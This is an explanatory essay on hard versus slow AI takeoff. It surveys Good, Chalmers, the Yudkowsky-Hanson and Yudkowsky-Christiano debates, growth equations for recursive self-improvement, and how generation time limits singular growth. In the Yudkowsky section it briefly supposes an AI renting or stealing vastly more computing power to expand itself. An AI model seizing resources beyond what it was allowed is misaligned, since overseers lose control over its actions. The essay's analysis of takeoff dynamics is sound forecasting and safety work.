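# Hard versus slow takeoff: iteration speed, testing cost and the limits of recursive self-improvement

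## What hard and slow takeoff mean, and the loop they are about

Takeoff is the period in which AI systems pass from roughly human ability to ability far beyond any person's. Most of the argument about it concerns one possible cause, usually called recursive self-improvement. AI companies use AI to help with the research that produces the next AI, and if the next AI is better at that research, it can help more with the one after it. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord deliberately defines the term broadly. His definition covers an AI that edits its own files as well as one that helps to build an entirely new system, whether people still do nearly all the work or none of it, and whether the gains explode or fizzle out. In *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself*, Booth (2026) counted Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies racing to automate AI research.

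A takeoff is hard if AI goes from roughly human research ability to far beyond it within days to months. It is slow if this takes years, with visible effects on the world along the way. Many writers say "fast" for hard and "soft" for slow. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, notes that people also call a hard takeoff "FOOM", a sound-effect word from a 2008 debate. Writers differ considerably on the durations these terms imply. According to a summary by the research group AI Impacts, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* puts a fast takeoff at minutes to days, a moderate one at months or years and a slow one at decades or centuries. Most of what people now call a slow takeoff is moderate on that scale.

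"Continuous" progress has no large jump between one system and the next, but it can still be very quick. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though it has no sudden steps. He was discussing a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and then less than a year to become significantly superhuman.

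When takeoff starts, how long it lasts, and whether one project pulls far ahead during it are separate questions, though people often merge them. Someone could expect human-level AI researchers in 2028 and then a ten-year takeoff, or none until 2060 and then a takeoff that finishes within a month. *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, a wiki page that tabulates the main positions, lists the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo as expecting no sudden jump by one project but still a decisive advantage for one.

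### Good's argument and the premise it leaves out

The statistician I. J. Good made the original case in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow, making the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

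Good's first step is hard to fault, since a machine that is better than people at everything intellectual is also better at designing machines. But that does not by itself imply an explosion, because Good did not say how much better the next machine would be or how long it would take to design. A smarter designer also starts from a better machine, which already contains the easy improvements, so the remaining ones are harder to find. An explosion requires the designer's extra skill to keep up with this extra difficulty, so that each designer finds its next step no harder than its predecessor found the last one.

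How far self-improvement goes depends on whether the gains shrink from one step to the next. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 20% more capable than itself, and each later gain is half the one before: 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%. The machines keep improving forever but never get more than about 46% above the starting point. If every gain is instead 20%, the fourth successor is about twice as capable as the original, and the thirteenth is more than ten times as capable. Good's argument is compatible with either series, and with any amount of time per step. Thirteen 20% steps would be a hard takeoff if each took a week and a slow one if each took a year.

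Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, put the argument into three premises: there will be human-level AI; soon afterwards there will be AI above the most intelligent human; and soon after that there will be AI as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. Good's reasoning supports the third premise, but it relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which says roughly that a given increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems one can design. Chalmers allowed "soon" to mean "within decades", so someone could accept the whole argument and still expect a slow takeoff.

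### Yudkowsky, Hanson and Christiano

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, gave the best-known case for the hard version in a 2008 blog post, *Hard Takeoff*. The post was part of a long debate with the economist Robin Hanson, later collected as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Human brains have stayed much the same while knowledge accumulated, and progress has been roughly exponential. An AI that improves AI, however, can use the results of its work to make itself more capable. Yudkowsky compared this to reinvesting the interest on a bond, which produces a different growth curve from spending it. Once this loop closes, he argued, progress should either peter out or go "FOOM". Progress gradual enough for people to follow would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, a target he called the "soft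 takeoff keyhole".

Yudkowsky also listed sources of sudden gain that don't require recursion. An AI improving too slowly to matter might rent or steal vastly more computing power. Hominid brains grew about fivefold in five million years, whereas a successful AI might expand onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. He also expected a discontinuity once an AI understood AI theory well enough to rewrite the textbook.

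The keyhole is the weak part of this argument. One reader pointed out under the post that its compound-interest equation, dy/dt = m·y, works for any growth rate m, so it can't distinguish fast from slow takeoff without an estimate of m. Another asked how Yudkowsky could rule out a six-month takeoff when he had declined to make quantitative predictions. He replied that one can judge the size of a target without predicting a path, and that the speeds humans find comfortable are a small part of all possible speeds. The reader answered that AI starts out tied to the human timescale, because people do the early work and build the parts. That seems right, at least for the early stage, and it means the starting speed isn't drawn at random from all possible speeds.

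Five years later, Yudkowsky (2013) recast the question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* as one of returns on reinvested thinking, and used the first nuclear reactor as an illustration. In Fermi's pile in Chicago in 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 further neutrons. The count took as long as two minutes to double only because a small share of the neutrons came out with a delay. If the same multiplication factor had not relied on those delayed neutrons, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. By analogy, AI research fizzles if its factor is below one, burns steadily if the factor is slightly above one, and explodes if the factor is far above one and there are no long delays. Yudkowsky argued for the explosion view and tentatively attributed the steady-burn view to Hanson.

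Hanson does expect very fast growth eventually. *AI Risk Again* (2023) predicts that, if past trends continue, the world economy will enter a transition sometime in the next few centuries that lasts about a decade, after which it may double every few months rather than every fifteen years or so, as it does now. But he doubts that the explosion could be local, with one small project growing from almost nothing to more than the rest of the world together. The project would have to keep its key innovation from everybody else, and its system would have to be far better in nearly all important fields and manage its own enormous internal coordination problems. *Foom Debate, Again* argues that dozens of factors affecting growth have come and gone over millions of years, but overall growth rates jumped suddenly and stayed up only three times, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Three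 cases are a weak guide, as Hanson admitted, and they are stronger evidence against a lone winner than against fast growth.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a more testable case for gradual takeoff in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that a slightly worse version of a powerful AI is easier to build, so somebody will build it first, and it will transform the economy before the more powerful one arrives. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now. He replies to Yudkowsky that AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before AI that is great at it. According to Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano still gives a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

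A takeoff that is "slow" in this sense can still be fast. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a forum post, works through the case in which AI can replace human labour perfectly and AI output triples every year. World output first doubles within a year when AI goes from matching human output to three times human output. In the four years before that, AI output grew about eighty-fold, from just over 1% of human output to 100%. Together with ordinary growth in human output, this slightly more than doubled world output over those four years, so the takeoff still counts as slow by Christiano's test.

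Yudkowsky rejected the test in a written exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He argued that regulators can keep self-driving cars off the road for years, so world output may stay on trend until an AI is strong enough to get around every such barrier. He also argued that a design with 95% of the technology might have less than a tenth of the impact, since chimpanzees share most of the human brain's design but have built no nuclear plants. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for science or technology, whereas companies work directly on making AI useful and will not pass up large, cheap gains. Yudkowsky answered that evolution did not select humans for nuclear engineering either, and that they still gained the general ability after a small change in design.

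Neither side's use of the chimpanzee comparison settles much. The objection to measuring takeoff by world output is stronger. Slow adoption alone could make a takeoff look sudden on Christiano's measure, regardless of how the AI systems themselves had progressed, so a definition based on research ability suits the feedback loop better than one based on economic growth.

### Once round the loop

The debaters of 2008 pictured a program that rewrites its own source code. In 2026 the loop is a company's routine work, and people and AI models share most of its stages. One example of a proposed change is a new filter that removes repetitive web pages from a model's training text. The filter is only a candidate improvement until tests show that it helps.

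1. Idea. A researcher, or an AI model working through earlier results, proposes the filter.
2. Code. An AI agent writes the filter and the scripts for the experiment, and a person may review them.
3. Small test. The laboratory trains two small models, one with the filter and one without, and compares how well they predict text they have not seen.
4. Larger test. It repeats the comparison at bigger sizes and alongside other candidates, because a gain in a small model can shrink or vanish in a large one, and two gains can overlap.
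5. Training run. The candidates that survive go into the recipe for the next large model, which then trains for weeks or months.
6. Evaluation. Testers measure what the new model can do and whether it is safe to use. Qualification is the collective name for the tests that a candidate or a model must pass before the laboratory adopts it.
7. Use in research. The new model takes over from the old one in proposing ideas, writing code and running experiments, and the next round starts.

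The generation time is the time from one such handover to the next. The first four stages run repeatedly, for many candidates at once, between large training runs. AI already helps with several of these stages. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* mentions AI that found better methods for training neural networks and a more efficient way to multiply matrices, and AI that writes code and runs experiments for new AI systems. How much this speeds up the whole loop is a separate question, which measurement can answer.

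Training has two phases. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection. For example, training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that "Paris" becomes more likely after "the capital of France is". Post-training then adapts the model for use, for instance by rewarding it whenever a program it has written passes its tests. A laboratory can repeat post-training on an existing pretrained model, which lets it complete the loop faster than if it pretrained a new one.

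All of this needs computing power, or compute, which has three main uses. A laboratory with 100,000 chips might use 50,000 to train its next large model, 20,000 for experiments such as the two filter tests, and 30,000 to run finished models for customers and its own staff. Chips in the last group also run the AI researchers, so the same chip can either run more AI researchers or test their ideas.

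Better methods reduce the training compute a laboratory needs to reach a given level of ability, and algorithmic efficiency measures this improvement. If the filter lets a model reach last year's score with half the compute, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so ten times the compute with methods three times as efficient gives thirty times the effective compute. A software-only takeoff would raise algorithmic efficiency while the number of chips hardly changed.

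### What has to hold for a hard takeoff

Bostrom's book splits the problem into the effort that goes into improving the system and the system's resistance to improvement, which he calls recalcitrance. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary, reports his view that effort would climb steeply once AI supplies most of it, and that resistance would probably fall. We can divide the problem further by looking at the research loop. AI can go far past human research ability within months, mostly by its own research, only if all of the following are true.

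1. Each gain in AI ability speeds up research enough to bring the next gain at least as quickly. In the economists' version, returns to research have to be above one.
2. The generation time falls to weeks or less, or each generation brings a very large gain. A long training run in every round would otherwise set the pace.
3. Testing keeps up. An AI that proposes a hundred times as many candidates helps little if the laboratory can test only twice as many, and the safety tests count too.
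4. Good ideas do not become harder to find faster than AI labour grows.
5. The available chips are enough for the experiments. Copying an AI researcher takes minutes, while a chip factory takes years to build.
6. AI takes over practically all of the research, its gains carry across to the tasks that matter, and the upper limit on ability lies far above the human level.

The six conditions are not independent, so multiplying their probabilities as if they were would make a hard takeoff look less likely than it is. Tests that use less compute, for example, also shorten the loop and free chips for other work, and a single discovery of the kind Yudkowsky has in mind might meet several conditions at once. It also matters which condition fails, because a low ceiling would stop improvement, while slow testing would only spread it over more years. Even if all six hold, Hanson's doubt about a lone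 winner would remain, since they could hold for several laboratories at the same time.

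## When self-improvement speeds up and when it dies out

Whether self-improvement speeds up or dies out depends on whether AI's research ability grows faster than the difficulty of the remaining research. In the 1990s, economists worked out how to compare the two for human researchers working on ordinary technology.

### An equation for finding ideas

Many growth models of that time implied that an economy with more researchers would grow faster. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, found this inconsistent with the record of the industrialised countries. He proposed a model in which long-run growth depends on how fast the population grows. Its central equation is:

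dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Applied to AI, A is algorithmic efficiency and dA/dt is how much it rises per month. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for the productivity of each researcher. The two exponents decide how the growth behaves:

- λ (lambda) measures how well extra researchers add up. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is 0.7, they make only about 1.6 times as much, because some of them duplicate each other's work or spend their time coordinating.
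- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate is proportional to L^λ / A^β. With the same researchers, each doubling of A halves the growth rate if β is 1, and cuts it by about 43% if β is 0.8.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives two examples of easy gains that AI research has already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of data.

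If the number of researchers stays fixed, growth in this model keeps slowing. Growth stays steady only if L^λ rises as fast as A^β, so each doubling of research labour yields λ/β doublings of A. This ratio is called the returns to research, r. If r is 1.25 and a field's research staff doubles every two years, its efficiency doubles 1.25 times every two years.

### When AI supplies the labour

Now suppose that AI does all the research while the number of chips stays the same. If algorithmic efficiency doubles, each AI researcher needs half as much computing power, so the same chips can run twice as many of them. Research labour is then C · A, where C is the compute for running AI researchers. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* puts this into Jones's equation:

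dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

The growth rate is now proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, every gain in efficiency raises the growth rate, so progress accelerates without outside help. If λ is smaller, every gain lowers the growth rate. The threshold is λ = β, or r = 1.

Ord uses r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. Here r means λ/β, so his exponent equals 1 + β(r − 1). Both cross one when λ equals β, but they generally differ elsewhere. For example, when λ is 1 and β is 0.8, r is 1.25 and his exponent is 1.2.

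To see the threshold's effect, suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. Each later doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before, and ten doublings multiply efficiency by about a thousand.

| | λ | β | r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 5.2 months | 1.7 months | 35 months |
| Exponential | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 60 months |
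| Fizzling | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 7.4 months | 39 months | 182 months |

In the accelerating case, doubling times shrink so fast that an endless series of doublings would fit into about 46 months. This is singular growth, in which the model reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. People who use such models think that something the equation leaves out will take over before that date. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) likewise predicts that growth rates will fall long before then, which would make the curve S-shaped. The model can still be useful if it describes the steep part well.

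A takeoff can cross the threshold and still be slow. A thousandfold gain in thirty-five months is slow by the usual definition, even though progress accelerates throughout. If the first doubling took one month instead of six, the same ten doublings would take less than six months, and even exponential growth would take only ten months. The starting speed therefore matters about as much as r.

Crossing the threshold does not cause a sudden change either. With λ at 1 and β at 0.99, r is just above one, and ten doublings take 58 months instead of 60. The model reaches infinity, but only after about 72 years.

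How quickly progress accelerates depends on λ − β. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) rewrites this as β(r − 1), so two forecasts with the same r can differ in pace if their values of β differ. They can also differ because "doubling time" is ambiguous. In one of the paper's illustrations, λ − β is 0.39 and efficiency starts growing at a rate that would double it every 4.5 months if the rate stayed constant. Because growth speeds up, the first doubling takes 3.9 months, and efficiency becomes infinite in the model after 16.7 months. If the first doubling itself takes 4.5 months, efficiency becomes infinite after 19 months.

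### The same threshold in research papers

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain the threshold with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. After two months, the same hardware can run two AI researchers.

Suppose each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last. The second then needs six papers, which takes two researchers three months, and the third needs eighteen, which takes four researchers four and a half months, so progress fizzles out. If each doubling needs only 50% more papers than the last, the second takes a month and a half, and the model reaches infinity after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates only if the number of papers needed less than doubles each time, because the number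 of researchers doubles.

Forethought defines r as the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. When research effort grows at a steady rate, the total grows at the same rate, so this definition agrees with λ/β, which compares efficiency with current effort. The toy model has no duplicated work, so λ is 1, and r is about 0.63 for the fizzle and 1.7 for the explosion.

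Self-improvement that eventually fizzles out can still be fast at first. If the first doubling after full automation takes a month and r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Together, the five doublings give about a thirtyfold improvement in under a year, which Forethought very roughly compares to the current yearly rate of progress, including better and more numerous chips. If r is 3 instead, the four doublings after the first month take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

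This analysis depends on r staying roughly constant, and the evidence for that is indirect. Forethought cites experience curves, which show that the costs of transistors and solar panels fell by a steady percentage each time cumulative production doubled, over several decades. But those curves measure production rather than research, and Forethought lists this assumption among the more likely sources of an error that would overturn the analysis. r also has to fall eventually, because efficiency has a physical limit. The size of r for AI research today is an empirical question.

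The toy model omits factors that could make self-improvement faster or slower than it predicts. Ord calls the process a "labour explosion" because the AI researchers become more numerous but no cleverer. He treats the model as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on becoming more intelligent. That reasoning is fair, but the model also assumes that research needs only labour. If research also needs experiments, and the chips for them are scarce, the model could be too optimistic.

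### Why full automation is not enough

Full automation makes research labour grow in proportion to A, but it doesn't make λ larger than β. In the fizzling row of the table, AI does all the research and every system designs a better successor, as Good imagined, yet growth slows from the first doubling.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to Good directly. It adds up feedback loops, each with a strength, or elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. In Jones's equation, existing technology affects new discoveries with a strength of 1 − β. AI labour adds a second loop with a strength of λ. Growth accelerates by itself if the sum is above one, which is again the condition λ > β. The first loop alone has been far too weak in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady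 progress has needed ever more research effort. The paper's rough calibration for AI today also puts the sum below one.

Automation could still bring a large jump in speed. Forethought estimated in 2025 that the compute needed to train a leading model could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and that this number would rise to many millions within a few years. If each copy matched a top researcher, the doubling time of AI software might drop from about six months to one or two months. The doubling time would then get shorter or longer depending on r.

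Such a jump speeds up progress only temporarily. Suppose AI tools make a fixed research staff ten times as productive and then stop improving. With λ at 1 and β at 0.8, progress is ten times as fast at first. But new ideas keep getting harder to find, and growth returns to its old rate once efficiency has risen about eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings. In a self-sustaining acceleration, the tools keep improving as efficiency rises, so the boost keeps growing.

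Ord describes a single, permanent speed-up. If AI made the whole course of research run ten times as fast, the world would get a decade of progress every year, and the curve of progress would keep its shape. Jones's equation implies that research effort would also have to grow ten times as fast as before. Ord thinks this speed-up would still bring many of the dangers of an intelligence explosion.

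*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) uses a reproduction number to separate the speed of self-improvement from its acceleration. Like the multiplication factor in Yudkowsky's reactor analogy, this number has a threshold of one. It is the boost that a small gain in AI ability gives to later research, multiplied by the share of that boost that survives testing and deployment, and divided by the rate at which research gets harder. In the simplest version of the model, more chips or staff increase the boost and the rate of rising difficulty in the same proportion, so research speeds up but the number doesn't change.

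Rapid progress is poor evidence of self-amplification. A well-funded laboratory can advance quickly even if each improvement leads to less than one further improvement of equal size, while a loop slightly above that threshold may look like ordinary progress for a long time. People can still be doing part of the work when the loop crosses the threshold, because crossing it depends on how much of each gain returns to research. On this account, full automation is neither necessary nor sufficient for acceleration.

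Several laboratories can also cross the threshold together when none does so alone. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's published ideas, tools and former employees. The combined number is 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1. This fits Hanson's picture of growth spread across many projects better than one in which a single project wins.

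The difference between pace and regime also matters for policy. Li and colleagues calculate what happens when some of the AI workforce moves from capabilities research to other work, such as safety. Moving a fixed share only delays the acceleration, but it can be stopped if the share keeps rising as AI improves. In the accelerating row of the table, the share would have to reach 75% by the tenth doubling to keep growth exactly exponential. Forethought suggests that people might end up near exponential growth without planning to, if they add restrictions when progress seems too fast and drop them when it seems too slow, much as governments did with COVID lockdowns.

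### Growth that outruns every exponential but never reaches infinity

In Jones's equation, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that this happens because the equation uses a power of A, and that it need not happen with other formulas.

The time A takes to reach infinity is the sum of the times it needs for each small gain, where each time is the size of the gain divided by the speed at that point. Growth is singular if this total is finite, as it is when A grows in proportion to any power of A above one. But a rising growth rate does not guarantee a finite total. In Ord's main counterexample, A grows in proportion to A · log(A), so its growth rate keeps rising, yet the total time is infinite.

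If A starts at 2 and takes six months to reach 4, then under this formula it squares itself every six months, reaching 16 after a year, 256 after eighteen months and 65,536 after two years. A eventually overtakes every exponential but remains finite at every date. Squaring the logarithm in the formula is enough to make A reach infinity in a finite time again.

With growth at A · log(A), ten doublings from that starting point take about 21 months. The accelerating case in the table takes 35 months, even though it reaches infinity after 46 months and A · log(A) never does. So whether a model has a singularity is a poor guide to how soon it reaches any particular level, which is what matters for a takeoff.

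Ord gives an example of how growth could fall between exponential and singular. Suppose there are A AI researchers, and sharing results makes each one more productive, but only in proportion to the logarithm of A. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had earlier favoured the same formula because it avoids infinite knowledge in a finite world. Ord admits that the range of formulas between exponential and singular growth is narrow, and that duplicated work or harder ideas could easily push growth out of it. The range becomes much wider once each round of improvement takes a definite amount of time.

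### What a record of past growth can settle

If growth followed a power of A exactly, one good measurement of the exponent would be enough to tell which regime holds. Ord warns that without this assumption, measurements over a finite period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because the outcome depends on how growth responds at every future level of A. Suppose some measure of AI grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If the monthly rate keeps rising by ten percentage points, the measure grows about 300-fold in a year but is still finite on every later date, even though the first three months look like the beginning of singular growth.

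The strength of the feedback can also change over time. Cunningham and colleagues note that acceleration need not last, though even a temporary spurt would be notable. In Burtsev's illustration, research gets harder as AI approaches the limit of its current methods. At 80% of the way to the limit, the difficulty rises five times as fast as at the start. If the boost to research stayed the same, a reproduction number that began at 2.5 would fall below one at 60% of the way.

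Even when the formula is known, telling acceleration from steady growth takes time. Li and colleagues consider an observer who sees every improvement when it arrives and accepts at most a 5% chance of error. They hold λ − β at 0.39. If each improvement raises capability by 1%, the observer needs 130 improvements, which take 6.6 months and leave about ten months before capability becomes infinite in the model. If each improvement doubles capability, the observer needs only nine, but they take 17 months on average and leave less than two months.

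Unlike real observers, this one knows the starting rate and exactly how strong any acceleration would be. Someone who knows only that there might be some acceleration, however weak, cannot say in advance how many improvements they would need to see to detect it. Real observers see model releases and benchmark scores, and have to guess which ideas were behind them.

Ord treats a measured exponent above one as some evidence for an explosion, and an exponent below one as some evidence against it. He would also look at whether the exponent is rising or falling, and at how far the time per round of improvement can shrink. But when the exponent is close to one, small errors can change the conclusion, and current measures of AI ability are rough.

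### Scores and their logarithms

The apparent shape of progress also depends on the scale. The Elo ratings of chess programs, for example, have risen roughly in a straight line for years, which looks steady and unspectacular. Over the same period, their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially, because Elo is a logarithmic scale. On the usual version, 400 more points mean ten times the odds of winning.

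Taking the logarithm of a measure can turn accelerating growth into decelerating growth. For example, a measure that grows as the tenth power of time speeds up, but its logarithm grows more and more slowly. For the same reason, *From AGI to ASI* allows that continued exponential growth in effective compute could appear as linear growth in AI capabilities, exponential growth or anything in between.

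The threshold r = 1 applies when A is measured so that doubling it doubles the amount of research AI can do. Few benchmarks work like this. If a benchmark score rises by ten points with every doubling of efficiency, exponential progress appears as a straight line. We therefore can't tell whether r is above or below one just from whether a chart of scores steepens or flattens.

Whether growth counts as singular, meaning that it reaches infinity on some finite date, depends less on the choice of scale than whether it is merely faster than exponential. If a quantity reaches infinity on some date, so does its logarithm, and Ord concludes that a search for singular growth can use either. The exception is a measure with a maximum, which can't reach infinity. Suppose an AI makes one error in ten tasks, then one in a hundred, then one in a thousand, and finally none. The average number of tasks between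 errors goes to infinity, while the success rate only rises from 90% to 100%.

Ord thinks this applies to a popular measure of AI progress, the time horizon published by the evaluation group METR. It is the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer work in METR's tests. It could still be worse than people at learning from a few examples or coming up with new ideas, and other systems might do the same work with far less compute.

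## How long one round of improvement takes

Jones's equation treats research as continuous, so every small gain in efficiency immediately adds to the labour that finds the next one. Real laboratories work in rounds, and an improvement can't help find the next one until a system that contains it is in use. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that whether growth can be singular depends on the length of a round, called the generation time. Ord took the term from fields such as population studies, where it means the average age of parents when their children are born.

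The time a round takes hardly matters when it is very short. If a microphone picks up a loudspeaker thirty metres away, the feedback grows in steps of about a tenth of a second, which listeners often don't notice. Longer rounds can slow growth, as in the Chicago reactor of Yudkowsky's analogy, where a few delayed neutrons were enough to keep the growth slow.

### Why singular growth needs ever shorter rounds

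Suppose an AI's research ability starts at 1, and each round adds the square of its current ability. If a round takes three months, ability rises to 2, then 6, 42 and 1,806, and reaches about 3.3 million after fifteen months. In the corresponding continuous equation, ability reaches infinity after three months. With rounds of fixed length, ability stays finite, because only finitely many rounds fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount. The same is true if rounds get shorter but never fall below some minimum length.

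Ord's theorem gives the exact requirement. Let Tₙ be the length of the nth round and ΔAₙ the gain in ability from it. Ability reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if both of these hold:

- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite time.
- ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without limit.

Ord calls the requirement on time the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes fit infinitely many steps into a finite stretch, and the requirement on ability the boundlessness condition. The proof has two cases. If the times add up to a finite total, infinitely many rounds finish before a finite date, and by the boundlessness condition they carry ability past every level. If the total is infinite, only finitely many rounds finish by any date, so ability is still finite.

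Infinitely many rounds of improvement can fit into a finite time only if the rounds shrink fast enough. If they last 12 months, 6, 3, 1.5 and so on, they all fit into 24 months. If they last 12 months, 6, 4, 3 and so on, with the nth taking 12/n months, they still shrink towards zero, but their total length has no limit, so only finitely many fit into any finite period. About 83 of these rounds fit into five years and more than 12,000 into ten.

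Exceeding one condition does not make up for failing the other. In one of Ord's examples, each round multiplies A by 2 to the power of A, which is extraordinarily fast growth, but the rounds shorten only as 1/n, so there is no singularity. In another, the gains shrink as 1/n, but the rounds shorten slightly faster than that, so ability goes to infinity in finite time. Singular growth therefore depends mostly on how fast the rounds shorten. Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone can make them arbitrarily short, so growth that keeps speeding up but stays finite becomes the normal case, rather than the narrow exception it was in the continuous equations.

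Generation time determines whether growth is singular, but not whether takeoff is hard. The AI in the example above becomes millions of times more capable in fifteen months even though its rounds never get shorter. Long rounds are an obstacle to a hard takeoff only if each one brings a modest gain.

### Generation time is not doubling time

Forecasters usually quote doubling times, which combine the length of a round with the size of its gain:

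Dₙ = Tₙ / log₂(Aₙ / Aₙ₋₁)

A round that takes one second and doubles ability has the same doubling time as one that takes two seconds and quadruples it. In the example with three-month rounds, the doubling time falls from 3 months in the first round to 1.9 in the second and 1.1 in the third, then to 17 days and 8 days. In Jones's equation, a doubling time falling towards zero would be a sign that ability is approaching infinity. In this example ability never becomes infinite, because the generation time stays at three months.

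The distinction also affects the accelerating case in the earlier table, where the tenth doubling takes 1.7 months. If a laboratory needs three months to turn a batch of ideas into a working system, nearly two doublings of that length have to happen within one round, while the system doing the research has neither improvement. The continuous equation assumes that each doubling speeds up research before there is a working system that includes it.

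### Solomonoff's example, with and without a floor

The classic example of shrinking rounds comes from computer hardware. Suppose AIs do all the research on making computers faster, and they run on those computers. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the AIs then think twice as fast and finish the second in one year. The third takes half a year, and if the pattern continues, computer speed becomes infinite at year 4.

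Suppose no round can take less than three months, perhaps because making the new chips takes that long. The first four doublings still take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and 3 months, so computers are 16 times as fast at year 3.75. The next doubling also takes three months, so at year 4 computers are 32 times as fast instead of infinitely fast, and there is no singularity. Speed then grows sixteenfold every year, much faster than at the start, and reaches 512 times the original at year 5.

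Ord's version simplifies a continuous model from Solomonoff (1985), *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, in which computing costs halve every four years and a steady budget buys artificial computer scientists. If the budget is $10 million a year and machines equal to the whole human computer science community cost $100 million, the number of scientists becomes infinite after about 11 years. With a tenth of that budget, it takes about 21.5 years. Solomonoff wrote that infinity was "a bit high" and that such results usually mean the equations have stopped applying, but he thought a hundredfold increase over the 11 years was very likely.

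In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec calculated how much faster each generation of computers has to be for progress to become singular, meaning infinite in a finite time. He first assumed that every innovation multiplies computer speed, as when a new design gets twice the computation out of the same number of parts. He considered this too optimistic, since some innovations make others obsolete, so he tried weaker assumptions. He found that progress is only exponential if speed grows in proportion to accumulated knowledge, but is singular if speed grows with the square of knowledge.

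Infinitely many rounds of improvement can fit into a finite time only if the rounds shorten quickly enough. If the nth generation of machines is n times as fast as the first, the nth round takes 1/n as long as the first, and the total time grows without limit. If it is n² times as fast and the first round takes a year, all the rounds together take less than twenty months. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, reported surprise at how little it takes to produce a singularity in a mathematical model. The models are less convincing about hardware. Ord notes that keeping computers improving has taken ever more labour and capital, and that there is a limit to how quickly a factory can start producing a new kind of chip.

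### The loops in use

AI can help improve itself through several loops, which range in length from seconds to decades. Faster thinking shortens only some parts of each loop.

- **Agent scaffolds.** A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools and instructions and organises its work. Ord puts the time for a redesign at seconds. Nearly all of that is thinking and coding, so it shrinks as models get faster. Trying the new scaffold on long tasks still takes as long as the tasks do.
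- **Post-training.** Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, produces a new version of its Composer model every five hours. According to Daily Dose of Data Science, each cycle collects billions of tokens, or small pieces of text, from people using the model. It turns their reactions into rewards, updates the model, tests it and releases it. Faster thinking shortens the engineering but not the wait for people to keep or reject the model's edits.
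- **Pretraining.** Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) put a leading model's training at about three months. Chips spend this time calculating. Faster thinking shortens the preparation, but it shortens the run itself only by finding better methods.
- **Gaps between releases.** In early 2025 the gap between one frontier model and the next was one to two years on the same estimate. This covers research, coding, tests and training, so a large part of it can shrink.
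- **Chip design and production.** A round usually takes years. AI can speed up the design work, but every new design has to go through manufacture before anyone can run a model on it.
- **New lithography.** Chipmakers print their finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and Ord expects a successor to that technology to take decades to design. Thinking faster would help with the theory and the drawings, and less with building and testing the machines.

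The short loops can't replace the long ones, because each short loop changes only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. Ord gives the example of an agent that repeatedly redesigns its own scaffold while the model inside stays the same. The agent might find some improvements, but it would probably run out of them soon. Cursor's five-hour cycle has a similar limitation, because a version that is slightly better at suggesting edits counts as a new generation only to the extent that it helps to build the next one.

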